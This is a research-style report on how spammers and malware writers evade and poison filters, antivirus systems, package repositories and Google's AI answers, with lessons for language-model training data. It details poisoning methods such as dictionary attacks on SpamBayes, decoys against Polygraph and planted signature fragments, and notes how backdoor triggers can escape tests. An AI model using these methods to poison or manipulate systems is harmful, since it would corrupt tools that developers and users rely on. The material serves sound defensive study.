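A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of search. The objection is partly fair. Spammers have much less to sell to someone searching for a poem or a bus timetable, so the table does not give a spam rate for all of Google. But a defence has to work where attackers have most to gain, and product searches are a good place to check that. No independent team seems to have repeated the measurement since, so it is unclear whether the 2024 changes lasted longer than those of 2022.

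### Machine-written pages and AI answers

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce the pages that Google's rule on scaled content forbids. Google released four spam updates in 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). The August update rolled out in less than three days. Google did not say what it targeted, but *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that it mainly hit mass-generated AI text.

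Stronger filtering may also hurt good sites. Pi Datametrics' *Google Algorithm Updates*, a page from a company that sells search data, describes how sites including that of Britain's National Health Service became sharply less visible in selected searches after the September update. A lower rank does not prove that Google made a mistake, but the NHS is unlikely to have been spamming.

Spammers now target Google's AI answers as well as its ordinary search results. AI Overviews answer a query with a generated summary of web pages, and AI Mode does so in a conversation. A company that wants these systems to recommend its product can publish an article on the best software of its kind and rank its own product first. Search Engine Roundtable reported that such lists had performed very well in ordinary search until early 2026, when most of the gains disappeared within about a month. In May, Google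 clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI answers (PPC Land, 2026). Enforcement may be harder than for ordinary results. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research at Cornell Tech on the difficulty of stopping the manipulation at its source.

The search consultant Lily Ray tested 100 queries about business software. When Google's AI answers cited a page on which a brand had ranked itself first, 83% of them did not recommend that brand, Rijo reports. Self-ranking still seems to have worked about one time in six, and such a list costs almost nothing to publish. The sample is small and covers a single industry, and Ray sells advice to companies that Google has penalised.

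All of this manipulates live retrieval rather than training. When someone asks for the best accounting software, the system fetches current pages and adds them to the model's input for that one answer, without changing what the model learned in training. A manipulative page loses its influence when it drops out of the results, and the company that published it can check within hours whether it worked. Poisoned training data takes effect more slowly and lasts longer.

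A crawler may save the list of accounting software while the list is also influencing live answers. Google's spam updates only partly protect against this, because a page that Google demotes stays on the web, where other crawlers can collect it.

### Why email turned out differently

Web spam may keep coming back partly because no clear line separates it from ordinary marketing. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use some form of search engine optimization, and much of that is harmless, such as a descriptive title. When two of the researchers independently sorted the most frequent sites into categories, they agreed on only 76%. Most of the disagreements they describe were over whether a low-effort review site should instead be classed as a magazine or as spam.

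Courts and regulators have not settled the matter. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's rule on site reputation. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission considered the rule to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) argued that the rule deprived thousands of publishers of crucial revenue. Google replied that a German court had already found its policy valid and reasonable, but it still gave way in part. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* explains that, from 30 August 2026, demotions imposed by Google's staff under this rule no longer apply to results shown to users in the European Economic Area. Google's staff can therefore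 demote a page as spam for readers in New York without affecting its ranking for readers in Dublin.

Email has borderline cases too, such as newsletters that people forgot they signed up for, but each recipient can decide with one click whether to treat them as spam. A search engine has to choose one policy for millions of people. The unclear boundary between spam and legitimate content helps explain why low-effort review sites keep returning, but it doesn't explain the whole problem, because 23% of Bing's most frequent sites were spam even by a standard that didn't count doubtful sites. For training data, the unclear boundary matters mainly for belief manipulation, since nobody has a legitimate reason to plant a backdoor.

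Web spam may also keep coming back because the rewards are high. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 paper on web spam, notes that most people look only at the first page of results, which typically has ten links. A business that reaches that page gets a steady supply of visitors already looking for what it sells. Fortune (2024) put the search optimization business at $76 billion in 2023. Bulk email paid far less per attempt, sometimes 0.1 cents a message.

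If rewards drive web spam, it should be concentrated where there is money to make. Affiliate links partly fit this prediction. Pages containing them make up 2.35% of the web collection and 29% of Google's product results. But they also make up 18% of ChatNoir's results for the same queries, so much of the increase probably comes from the subject, since people who write about headphones often link to shops. Efforts to climb Google's rankings may explain much of the gap between ChatNoir and Google. Email supports the prediction better, because providers contained cheap bulk advertising but not lucrative targeted fraud.

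The most convincing reason is that spammers can buy a reputation on the web. Under its stated policies, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This is sensible because a new page has no record of its own, but it gives an advantage to anyone who acquires a good domain or rents part of one. Bevendorff and colleagues found that some of the spam sites in their results were on domains that the original owners had probably sold or lost to hijackers.

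Email spammers also took advantage of Gmail's reputation by sending from Gmail accounts, but Google gained nothing from those accounts and had no reason to tolerate them. A publisher that rents out a section of its website to spammers does have a reason, because it gets paid. Email reputations also change faster, since mail providers get new evidence with every message and a sender who starts spamming soon loses a good score. A web domain builds its reputation over years, and someone who buys it may profit for weeks or months before search engines lower its ranking.

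Google's new approach in Europe reduces what a renter gains from a site's reputation without punishing the publisher. Its systems can classify a rented section as separate from the main site, so that over time the section ranks on its own merits. This works for search because Google can keep revising a page's rank after indexing it. A corpus builder who accepts a page because of its domain's reputation has to discover the change of owner before training begins.

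## Why did antivirus software move beyond recognising known malware?

Early antivirus software recognised known malicious programs, and malware writers got around it by making each copy look different. Antivirus makers then started to judge programs by what they did and how widely they were used. Operating system makers also began to restrict what an unknown program could do, or whether it could run at all. These restrictions have lasted better than any method of recognising malware, but they make it harder to publish and install software freely.

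### Signatures and disguises

Early antivirus programs compared every file with a list of signatures. A signature could be a run of bytes found in one virus and, ideally, in no legitimate program, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole file that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. Checking signatures is fast and causes few false alarms, but somebody first has to get a copy of the malware, analyse it and send the signature to users.

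Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. Suppose a signature is the word PRUNE. A copy of the virus that shifts every letter one place along the alphabet contains QSVOF instead, and a copy that shifts them two places contains RTWPG, so the signature matches neither. But the virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything else, so each copy starts with a short unencrypted routine that decrypts the rest. Antivirus makers wrote signatures for that routine.

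Polymorphic viruses change the decryption routine too. They add instructions that do nothing, or swap one instruction for another with the same effect, until two copies have no run of bytes in common that could serve as a signature. Antivirus makers countered this with emulation. The antivirus software runs a suspect file in a simulated computer, waits for it to decrypt itself and then searches the result for known signatures. Some malware now checks whether it is running in a simulated computer and, if so, does nothing suspicious.

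Criminals who could not write a polymorphic virus could disguise their malware in a similar way with a packer, which compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds a routine that unpacks it when it starts. Running the same malware through a packer with new settings produces a file with a new hash. Software companies also use packers to save space or deter copying, so an antivirus product that blocked every packed file would block many legitimate programs.

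The number of new malicious files grew enormously. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, counted 94,966 new malicious programs for Apple's macOS in 2018 and put them at 0.15% of all new malware, which implies about 170,000 new malicious programs a day across all platforms. AV-TEST's statistics page, *Malware*, now gives over 450,000 a day, though this includes unwanted applications. The page gave the same figure in July 2022, so it is not a good guide to recent growth. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in the twelve months to October 2025, 7% more than the year before.

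Most of these files are probably variants of existing malware, since one program repacked a thousand times counts as a thousand files. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly and few pose a lasting threat. Short-lived files are still a problem for signatures, because criminals may have stopped using a file by the time its signature reaches users.

### Cohen's proof

No detector can identify every virus without ever making a mistake. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, published a proof of this, using the term "virus" for a program that alters other programs to include a copy of itself. The proof supposes that a perfect detector exists and then describes a program that it must get wrong. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the program's code and calls it CV, for "contradictory virus". The argument has four steps:

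1. Suppose that D is a perfect detector. Given any program, it answers "virus" or "not a virus", and it is always right.
2. A virus writer builds D into a new program, CV. When CV starts, it runs D on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is therefore not a virus, and D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. CV is therefore a virus, and D was wrong again.

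D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. David Chess and Steve White later proved the stronger result that a virus can rewrite its own code in such a way that no program can detect it without false alarms. This is true even of a program that only has to detect that one virus, and even when analysts have a copy of the virus and understand it completely.

The proof leaves a lot of room for useful detectors. Any detector has to be wrong about at least one program, but it could be right about every program that anyone is likely to encounter. A detector can also avoid missing any virus if its users accept false alarms. The simplest example is a detector that blocks every program not on an approved list.

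A defender who discovers CV can add its signature to D. The improved detector catches CV, but a virus writer can build a new contradictory program around the improved version. The proof therefore allows steady progress but rules out a final version of the detector. The proof also assumes that the virus writer has a copy of the detector. This was realistic when antivirus companies sold the whole product on a disk, and it is realistic for training data when a developer publishes its corpus filters.

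### What antivirus makers added

Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does while it runs. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, can look new in every copy, but it still has to encrypt the files. A product that detects an unfamiliar program rewriting hundreds of documents can stop it and restore the files. But the malware has already started by then, and a program that steals one password may finish before it does anything unusual.

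With cloud reputation, the product sends a file's hash to the antivirus maker, whose servers record how many customers have the file and when it first appeared. A file found on only one computer is suspicious, so this check works well against polymorphic viruses, which change with each copy. A program that a small developer finished this morning also looks suspicious, just as a new mail server does to Gmail. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) points out that keeping some detection technology on the maker's servers also stops malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules.

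Antivirus makers also train classifiers on large collections of malicious and clean files. A classifier scores a new file on features such as which system functions it calls and how random its contents look, so it can catch previously unseen variants, but it needs retraining as malware changes. The makers get many of their training files from each other, partly through services such as VirusTotal, which checks an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus products and shares it with the companies behind them. A malicious file found by one company's customer can therefore help protect other companies' customers.

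A March 2026 test by AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, gives an idea of how much these additions contribute. The testers tried 10,000 malicious files on 20 consumer products. Each product scanned the files first offline and then online. The testers then ran any file the product had still not detected, to see whether the product could block the malware or reverse its changes.

| Stage | Average share stopped | Missed out of 10,000 |
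|---|---|---|
| Scan without internet | 91.2% | 880 |
| Scan with internet | 96.8% | 320 |
| Scan with internet, then running the file | 99.79% | 21 |

Panda had the weakest offline scan, detecting only 56.1% of the files, but stopped 99.17% in the end. It also raised 54 false alarms on clean files, the most of any product. Kaspersky stopped 99.97% with two false alarms, and the antivirus software built into Windows stopped 99.93% with three, so strong protection does not require many false alarms.

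The test may overstate how well the products detect malware. AV-Comparatives chose recent malware that was already widespread and stopped collecting it about a month before the test, which gave the makers time to find and study the same files. On the other hand, it removed some files that every product had detected, which lowers the scores. The 20 products' results are also not independent, because several companies license a competitor's detection engine. According to AV-Comparatives' list, the products use 13 engines between them.

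A separate AV-Comparatives test of business products used 400 real-world cases from March to June 2026. According to JStories, three products shared the best score of 99.8%, or about one miss in 400. With so few cases, one more miss would noticeably change a product's score.

Neither test covers an attacker who logs in with a stolen password and never installs malware. According to the software company Swif (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware. CrowdStrike's customers are mostly organisations, so the share for home users may be very different. But success against malicious files has probably pushed some attackers towards other methods, as better spam filters pushed spammers towards small targeted campaigns.

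### Restricting programs instead of recognising them

In an early version of the work, Cohen (1984) concluded that only a system that limits sharing or general computation could potentially protect against viruses. If one user can pass a program to a second, who can pass it to a third, a virus can follow the same path. Cohen thought limiting how far programs could spread was the only practical option, since few people want a computer that shares nothing or cannot run new programs.

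The end of AutoRun is the clearest example of such a limit. AutoRun let Windows start a program from a USB stick when someone plugged it in, and worms such as Conficker used it to spread between computers. Microsoft disabled this for USB sticks in Windows 7, and in February 2011 released an update that did the same for the older Windows XP and Vista.

Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reports that infections per scanned computer by malware that used AutoRun were 59% lower on Windows XP and 74% lower on Vista in May 2011 than in 2010. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports 1.3 million fewer infections on the two systems in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

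The update very likely caused most of this fall. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* reports that infections barely changed on Windows 7, which already had the new behaviour, or on an older version of XP that Microsoft no longer supported. Another cause, such as a police operation or a better removal tool, would probably have reduced infections on those systems too.

Microsoft had offered the update since 2009 to users who went looking for it, according to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011). Infections fell when Microsoft began installing it automatically, and the 82% in the headline is the largest fall on any version of Windows. Some of the malware had other ways to spread, as Graham Cluley's *USB Autorun malware on the wane* (2011) points out, so the update did not eliminate it. But malware writers could not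 reverse the fall by disguising their files, because Windows no longer started any program from a USB stick by itself, whether harmful or not. Microsoft later took a similar approach to macros, small programs inside Office documents, by blocking them in files from the internet.

Sandboxing lets a program run but limits what it can reach. On a phone, each app normally has its own storage and needs permission to use the camera or read the contacts. A malicious torch app therefore cannot simply read a banking app's files. But it can still ask for permissions it does not need, which many users will grant, or exploit a flaw in the sandbox.

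Code signing lets a computer check who released a program. The developer signs the program with a private key, and the operating system verifies the signature before running the program. If someone has altered the program since it was signed, the check fails. As with email authentication, a valid signature identifies a developer whom the operating system can block, but it does not show that the program is safe. A criminal may also sign malware with a key stolen from another developer.

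### Reviewed app stores

A reviewed app store examines apps before offering them to users and removes those that later turn out to be harmful. Google Play does this for Android phones, but Android also allows sideloading (installing apps from elsewhere), so researchers can compare the two sources.

Google reported that harmful apps affected 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play in 2018, and eight times that share of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026) reports over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, but does not explain how the company calculated this or whether it counted apps, installations or devices. Forsythe manages Android app safety at Google, which was using the figure to justify new restrictions on sideloading.

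Outside researchers also found a difference. The security company NortonLifeLock and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid studied 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Users of alternative app stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter unwanted apps as Google Play users, according to Tom's Guide's *Two-thirds of Android malware comes through Google Play*. *ModZoo* (2024), a study of apps modified by someone other than the developer, found that these were ten times as likely to be marked as malicious.

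We can't tell from these comparisons how much of the difference comes from Google's review. People who look for pirated games take more risks than people who install only their bank's app, and might get more malware from any store. NDTV reports that the 2019 study also found that 67.2% of malicious installations came from Google Play and only 10.4% from other stores. The researchers attributed this to the huge number of downloads from Google Play. Review lowers the risk of each download, but many people are still harmed because there are billions of downloads.

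### Where anyone may publish

Programmers rarely write all of their own code. They download packages of ready-made software from public repositories such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish there, and other people's computers fetch new versions automatically. These repositories therefore resemble the open web, where training data is collected, more than a reviewed app store does.

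The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, showed how fast malware can spread in such a system. It steals the credentials of a developer who installs an infected package, then uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. CyberScoop reported that a new version in November 2025 infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories on GitHub in less than 24 hours. After the worm's code became public, the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that any competent attacker could now repeat the attack.

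Defenders often noticed infected software quickly. In May 2026 attackers released 639 infected versions of 323 npm packages, most of them within an hour. *600+ npm Packages Compromised* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the security company Socket detected them in a median of 6.7 minutes. But npm made new versions available immediately, so some computers could install them before anyone gave a warning.

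In 2026 GitHub, which runs npm, began letting a package's maintainers require one of them to approve every release, so a stolen publishing credential is no longer enough to publish one (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). This protects only packages whose maintainers opt in. GitHub also announced limits on scripts that run during installation, which attackers had used to steal credentials as quickly as possible. In July Microsoft (2026) found an attack on the AsyncAPI project's packages in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, not during installation. Whether or not the attackers were reacting to GitHub's plans, limits on installation scripts would not have stopped them.

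Later that month npm began to scan packages before anyone could install them. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) puts the usual delay at about five minutes. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but doubted that the scanner would work, because GitHub's existing technology was leaving hundreds of malicious packages available every day. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four releases containing the May worm passed the scan in September. Their payload had the same hash as in May, and that hash was public, so an ordinary signature check would have caught them. Signatures of known malware are therefore still useful.

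Signed records of origin did not stop the ChainDrop worm either. npm packages can carry provenance, a signed statement of which source code and build system produced them. Palo Alto Networks describes the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance, which appeared in May 2026. In August, ChainDrop infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion installations a month. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, explains that the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added their code to the official source and made a normal release. The provenance was accurate, because the package did come from the official source, but it could not show that attackers controlled the account.

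InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a disagreement among developers over whether to rely on delays or signing. These cases favour delay, at least against worms. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided most of the May releases, while one that checked only for valid provenance would have accepted ChainDrop. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware first. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023, and a day's delay would have done little against such a quiet campaign.

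Malware writers are still adapting old ways of hiding code. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) described packages that use other packages as the key to their hidden malware. A scanner that examines one of these packages alone may find only encrypted data, much as early scanners did with encrypted viruses.

Repositories of AI models face a similar problem. Some models come in a format called pickle, and loading a pickle file can run code on the user's computer. Scanners check these files for suspicious commands. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and descriptions of them, so loading a file cannot start a hidden program, but the numbers may still encode a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data.

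### What lasted, and the price in openness

Antivirus products and app stores have kept the harm from mass-produced malware fairly low for people who use them. They have done less against stolen passwords. Open repositories have not contained harm at all, since an attacker with one stolen account can still affect hundreds of packages within hours.

Users still pay little for antivirus software, even though the number of malicious files has grown. Windows includes an antivirus product at no extra charge, and free products from Avast and AVG stopped 99.97% of the files in the March test. Licensed engines and shared samples help keep prices low, because one company's analysis can protect the customers of several others. Antivirus makers must still collect samples and update their products, whereas Microsoft did not need to change its AutoRun rule for each new worm.

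Sandboxing and the removal of AutoRun are also the most effective defences against attackers who know exactly how they work. Microsoft's changes to AutoRun were public, but knowing about them did not help worms spread by USB stick. Cloud detection, by contrast, depends partly on hiding its rules from malware writers.

Restrictions on unknown programs also affect honest developers. Since 30 September 2026, developers anywhere in the world have had to verify their identity with Google and register their apps before people in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand can install them in the normal way from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will start to apply worldwide in January 2027 and later cover every source of apps. Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installations, so most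 users will notice nothing. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

People can still install unregistered apps, but Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that Google deliberately made this harder. The steps include restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours (Android Authority, 2026). The delay is meant to protect people whom a scammer is pressuring over the phone, and it could well do so, but it also discourages someone who wants to try a friend's app.

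The campaign Keep Android Open objects that Google will decide which software people may trust on devices they own. It objects to the inconvenience, but also argues that a developer who writes an app for political dissidents may have good reason not to give Google a passport, and that a central register of developers makes it easier for governments to apply pressure. Google argues that anonymity lets criminals return under a new name each time it blocks them. Both arguments are sound, and we cannot use malware statistics to decide how much anonymity is worth giving up for fewer infections.

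## What happened when attackers poisoned spam filters and antivirus systems?

Spam filters and antivirus systems learn partly from mail and files that attackers send, so attackers can poison them as well as evade them. Spammers have cast false votes on what counts as spam at Yahoo and Gmail, and unidentified attackers tricked several antivirus companies into blocking harmless software. Microsoft repaired the damage from one such attack within eight hours. But researchers have poisoned a spam filter in a way that none of their tests revealed.

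### Ruining a filter with truthfully labelled spam

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker can ruin a spam filter even if every label it learns from is correct. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that scores words and messages much as Graham's does. Unlike Graham's, SpamBayes doesn't double the figure for good mail, and it makes a small adjustment for rare words, which is left out of the example below. It treats a message scoring up to 0.15 as good, one scoring above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

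The attacker sends messages that each contain tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labels them as spam. When the filter next retrains, it treats those ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to misfile good mail. If this happens often enough, the recipient switches the filter off, and the attacker's advertisements get through.

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 good ones, and the attacker adds 101 messages that all contain the three words below.

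| Word | Good messages with it | Spam with it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meeting | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| compost | 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| trellis | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

All three words start as equally strong signs of good mail. The attack hardly affects "meeting", which appears in a fifth of good messages, but it turns "trellis" into a strong sign of spam. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that rare words are the easiest to corrupt but also the least likely to appear in later mail. An attacker who includes a whole dictionary doesn't have to choose between rare and common words.

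Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages from a public collection based on email from the energy company Enron. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and used 90,000 words common in online discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. An English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

The attack is more conspicuous than you would expect from the 1% figure. At 2%, the 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, so a limit on message length might have stopped them. Nelson and colleagues believed an attacker could adjust to such a limit, but they didn't test this.

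Researchers also tested a narrower attack, in which a dishonest contractor tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the competitor's name and products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each targeted message and sent 300 attack messages, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targeted messages. This percentage is rough because there were only 20 targets.

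### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

As a defence, Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how much harm a message would do if the real filter learned from it. The defender trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on 50 other messages. The defender does this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

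RONI caught every dictionary message in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. On average, adding a dictionary message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the good messages, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam message. That gap is fairly narrow. An attacker who spread the same words over many shorter messages would presumably do less harm with each one, so some might get past RONI.

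RONI failed against the narrower attack because the 50 test messages did not include the competitor's bid, which had not arrived yet. A backdoor in a language model is similarly hard to detect if the tests don't include its trigger.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the score thresholds after each training run, reasoning that the attack raises the scores of good mail and spam together. This stopped the filter from classifying good mail as spam. But it put almost all spam in the "unsure" category, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the messages, so the user still had to sort it by hand.

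### False votes at Yahoo and Gmail

Real spammers have attacked the labels. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers used large numbers of automated accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which let them keep sending from the same IP addresses for longer.

Rao and Reiley report that in 2009, 63% of "not spam" votes at Yahoo came from users who never cast a "spam" vote. Most people who vote also have spam to report, so an account that casts only "not spam" votes is suspicious, though some honest users may do the same.

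Ramachandran and colleagues analysed four months of votes and developed a method that groups accounts by their behaviour. It found 1.1 million suspect accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%, and was nearly ten times as effective as existing methods of this kind. At that rate, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. This would be a serious mistake if the provider closed the accounts, but a minor one if it only ignored their votes.

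Rao and Reiley describe these as sleeper accounts that spammers had created, while Ramachandran and colleagues describe them as compromised accounts, which suggests that spammers had taken them over from real users. A stolen account has a history of legitimate use, so checking an account's age would help against newly created accounts but not stolen ones. A provider therefore also needs to look for accounts that vote together.

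Spammers also made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*. Bursztein, who worked on preventing abuse at Google, does not explain how the company noticed each attempt or how much extra spam reached users.

He recommends limiting how many training examples any user or IP address can contribute, so that a small group cannot dominate the data. Before releasing a new classifier, the defender should compare its decisions with the old one's on the same mail and test it on a trusted set of examples. Gmail also combines its classifiers with sender reputation and other systems, so misleading one of them may not be enough to get spam through.

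Limits on each account encourage attackers to acquire more accounts, and Bursztein describes an active black market in them. Attackers also use false reports to harm other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its rank in app stores. Bursztein therefore advises companies to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before they penalise anyone.

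### Misleading automatic signature writers

Antivirus analysts could not write signatures fast enough to stop worms, malicious programs that spread themselves across networks. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems to write them automatically. One system, Polygraph, collected suspicious network traffic and looked for strings that every sample of a worm had in common. A worm can disguise most of its content, but exploiting a particular flaw usually requires a few fixed bytes.

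In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song defeated Polygraph by adding unnecessary strings to a worm. Suppose the worm needs the string "PRUNE", and its author also puts "fern" in most copies. If all the samples that Polygraph collects happen to contain both, its signature will require both, and any copy without "fern" will get through.

With many optional strings, this happens often. If a worm has *α* of them, each copy includes each string with probability *p*, and Polygraph collects *s* samples, the expected number of optional strings in the signature is:

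*k* = *α* × *p*ˢ

For 400 strings, a probability of 0.995 and 100 samples, *k* is about 242. A later copy matches only if it contains all of them, so the share of copies that the signature misses is:

1 − *p*ᵏ = 1 − 0.995²⁴² ≈ 0.70

Every sample in this example really is a worm, so the labels are correct, as they were in the attack on SpamBayes. In one simulation, such tricks let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%. Under conditions in which Polygraph missed 70% of worm copies, a similar system called Hamsa missed only 5%. Hamsa stops adding strings to a signature once it causes few enough false alarms, so it picks up fewer irrelevant strings.

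Polygraph compares suspicious traffic with a sample of normal traffic, and its designers suggested using a sample that predates the worm. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can still poison that sample by putting chosen strings into normal traffic before even finding a flaw to exploit. When the worm later uses those strings, the system must either miss the worm or block legitimate traffic.

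*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that decoys could defeat Polygraph, a system that generates signatures for detecting worms. Each copy of the worm also sent a harmless message that shared random strings with that copy but lacked the bytes needed for the attack. Polygraph tended to group each copy with its decoy rather than with other copies, so it failed to find what the copies had in common. Its designers had reported that it could tolerate 80% irrelevant traffic, but it failed when decoys made up 50% of the traffic. A system's tolerance of accidental errors therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will withstand an attacker.

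These were laboratory attacks, and Newsome and colleagues noted that nobody had yet deployed such systems widely. They recommended running the vulnerable program and observing which parts of a message let the worm take control. Strings like "fern" have no effect on the program, so this method would ignore them.

### Harmless files that looked infected

Besides sharing samples, some antivirus companies had begun to copy each other's verdicts. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at Kaspersky, describes a test in which a German computer magazine created a clean file and asked Kaspersky to flag it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal were flagging it too. Reuters reported that in a later experiment by Kaspersky, as many as 14 companies declared ten harmless files dangerous within a week and a half.

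Boris Sharov, the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told Krebs on Security (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did.

Attackers exploited this trust on a larger scale in March 2013. Microsoft's Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that someone inserted fragments of malware signatures into hundreds of clean files. According to their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), the attacker submitted the files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Microsoft's automated system judged the files malicious and based new signatures on their clean parts, so the signatures also matched the genuine software.

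On 7 March, Microsoft's products wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. Many of them called to complain. Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters that he needed about six hours to find the cause. Microsoft corrected the signatures and released fixes within eight hours.

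The effects of an attack on Kaspersky took much longer to appear. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015), the company's head, Eugene Kaspersky, writes that for several months in 2012 the company received altered copies of popular programs, including the Steam games software, and its system stored them as malware. False alarms began in November, when the makers of the genuine programs released updates that resembled the altered copies. The company then changed its detection algorithms, but more altered files arrived throughout 2013.

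Nobody has established who was responsible. In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported that two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of trying for more than ten years to cause false alarms at Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other competitors. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies that copied his products. Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" (Kaspersky Lab, 2015) and repeated the denial two weeks later, when Reuters asked about leaked emails. Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked a competitor.

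The defenders had to fix their systems without knowing who was attacking them. Microsoft stopped giving weight to other companies' detections and began requiring anyone who shared samples to state where the samples came from. It also made its automatic signatures match files more exactly and monitored reports from customers' computers for unusual patterns. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that the company had received about four waves of bad samples a year, which stopped after it added filters and improved its detection. By 2015 security executives described false alarms as much less of a problem, though the attackers may have given up.

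The poisoned files also contaminated the industry's tests. Batchelder and Jia report that two appeared in AV-TEST's August 2013 test set because the testers relied on samples from the same companies. An antivirus product could have improved its score by detecting a harmless file.

### What a builder of language models can use

Microsoft could reverse the damage quickly because it could correct or withdraw each signature separately. A language model has no separate items to correct, so removing poison may mean retraining it from scratch. Customers also called Microsoft when their printers stopped working, but few people would complain if a chatbot recommended Citroën slightly too often.

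Frequent retraining lets mail providers discard false votes and quickly train a new filter, but it also gives attackers repeated opportunities to poison the training data. Huang and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on a system that detected unusual network traffic and retrained every week. The attacker added a little extra traffic and increased it by 1% to 15% a week so that a later flood would look normal. Faster increases worked within a few weeks, but slower ones, which took many weeks, were harder to notice.

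Developers pretrain large language models much less often than mail providers update their filters. This gives attackers fewer chances to poison a model gradually, but it also delays corrections. Poisoned data can remain in circulation for years because developers such as Meituan reuse old crawls.

Trusted tests like the ones Gmail used can miss a carefully designed attack. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment by Kaspersky's researchers on a model that temporarily holds back suspicious email. To make it hold back one company's legitimate mail, they added spam to the training data with technical headers similar to those of the company's mail. This required poisoning 5% of the data, or five million messages in a training set of 100 million. When they made the model react only to messages with a particular date, 0.1% was enough.

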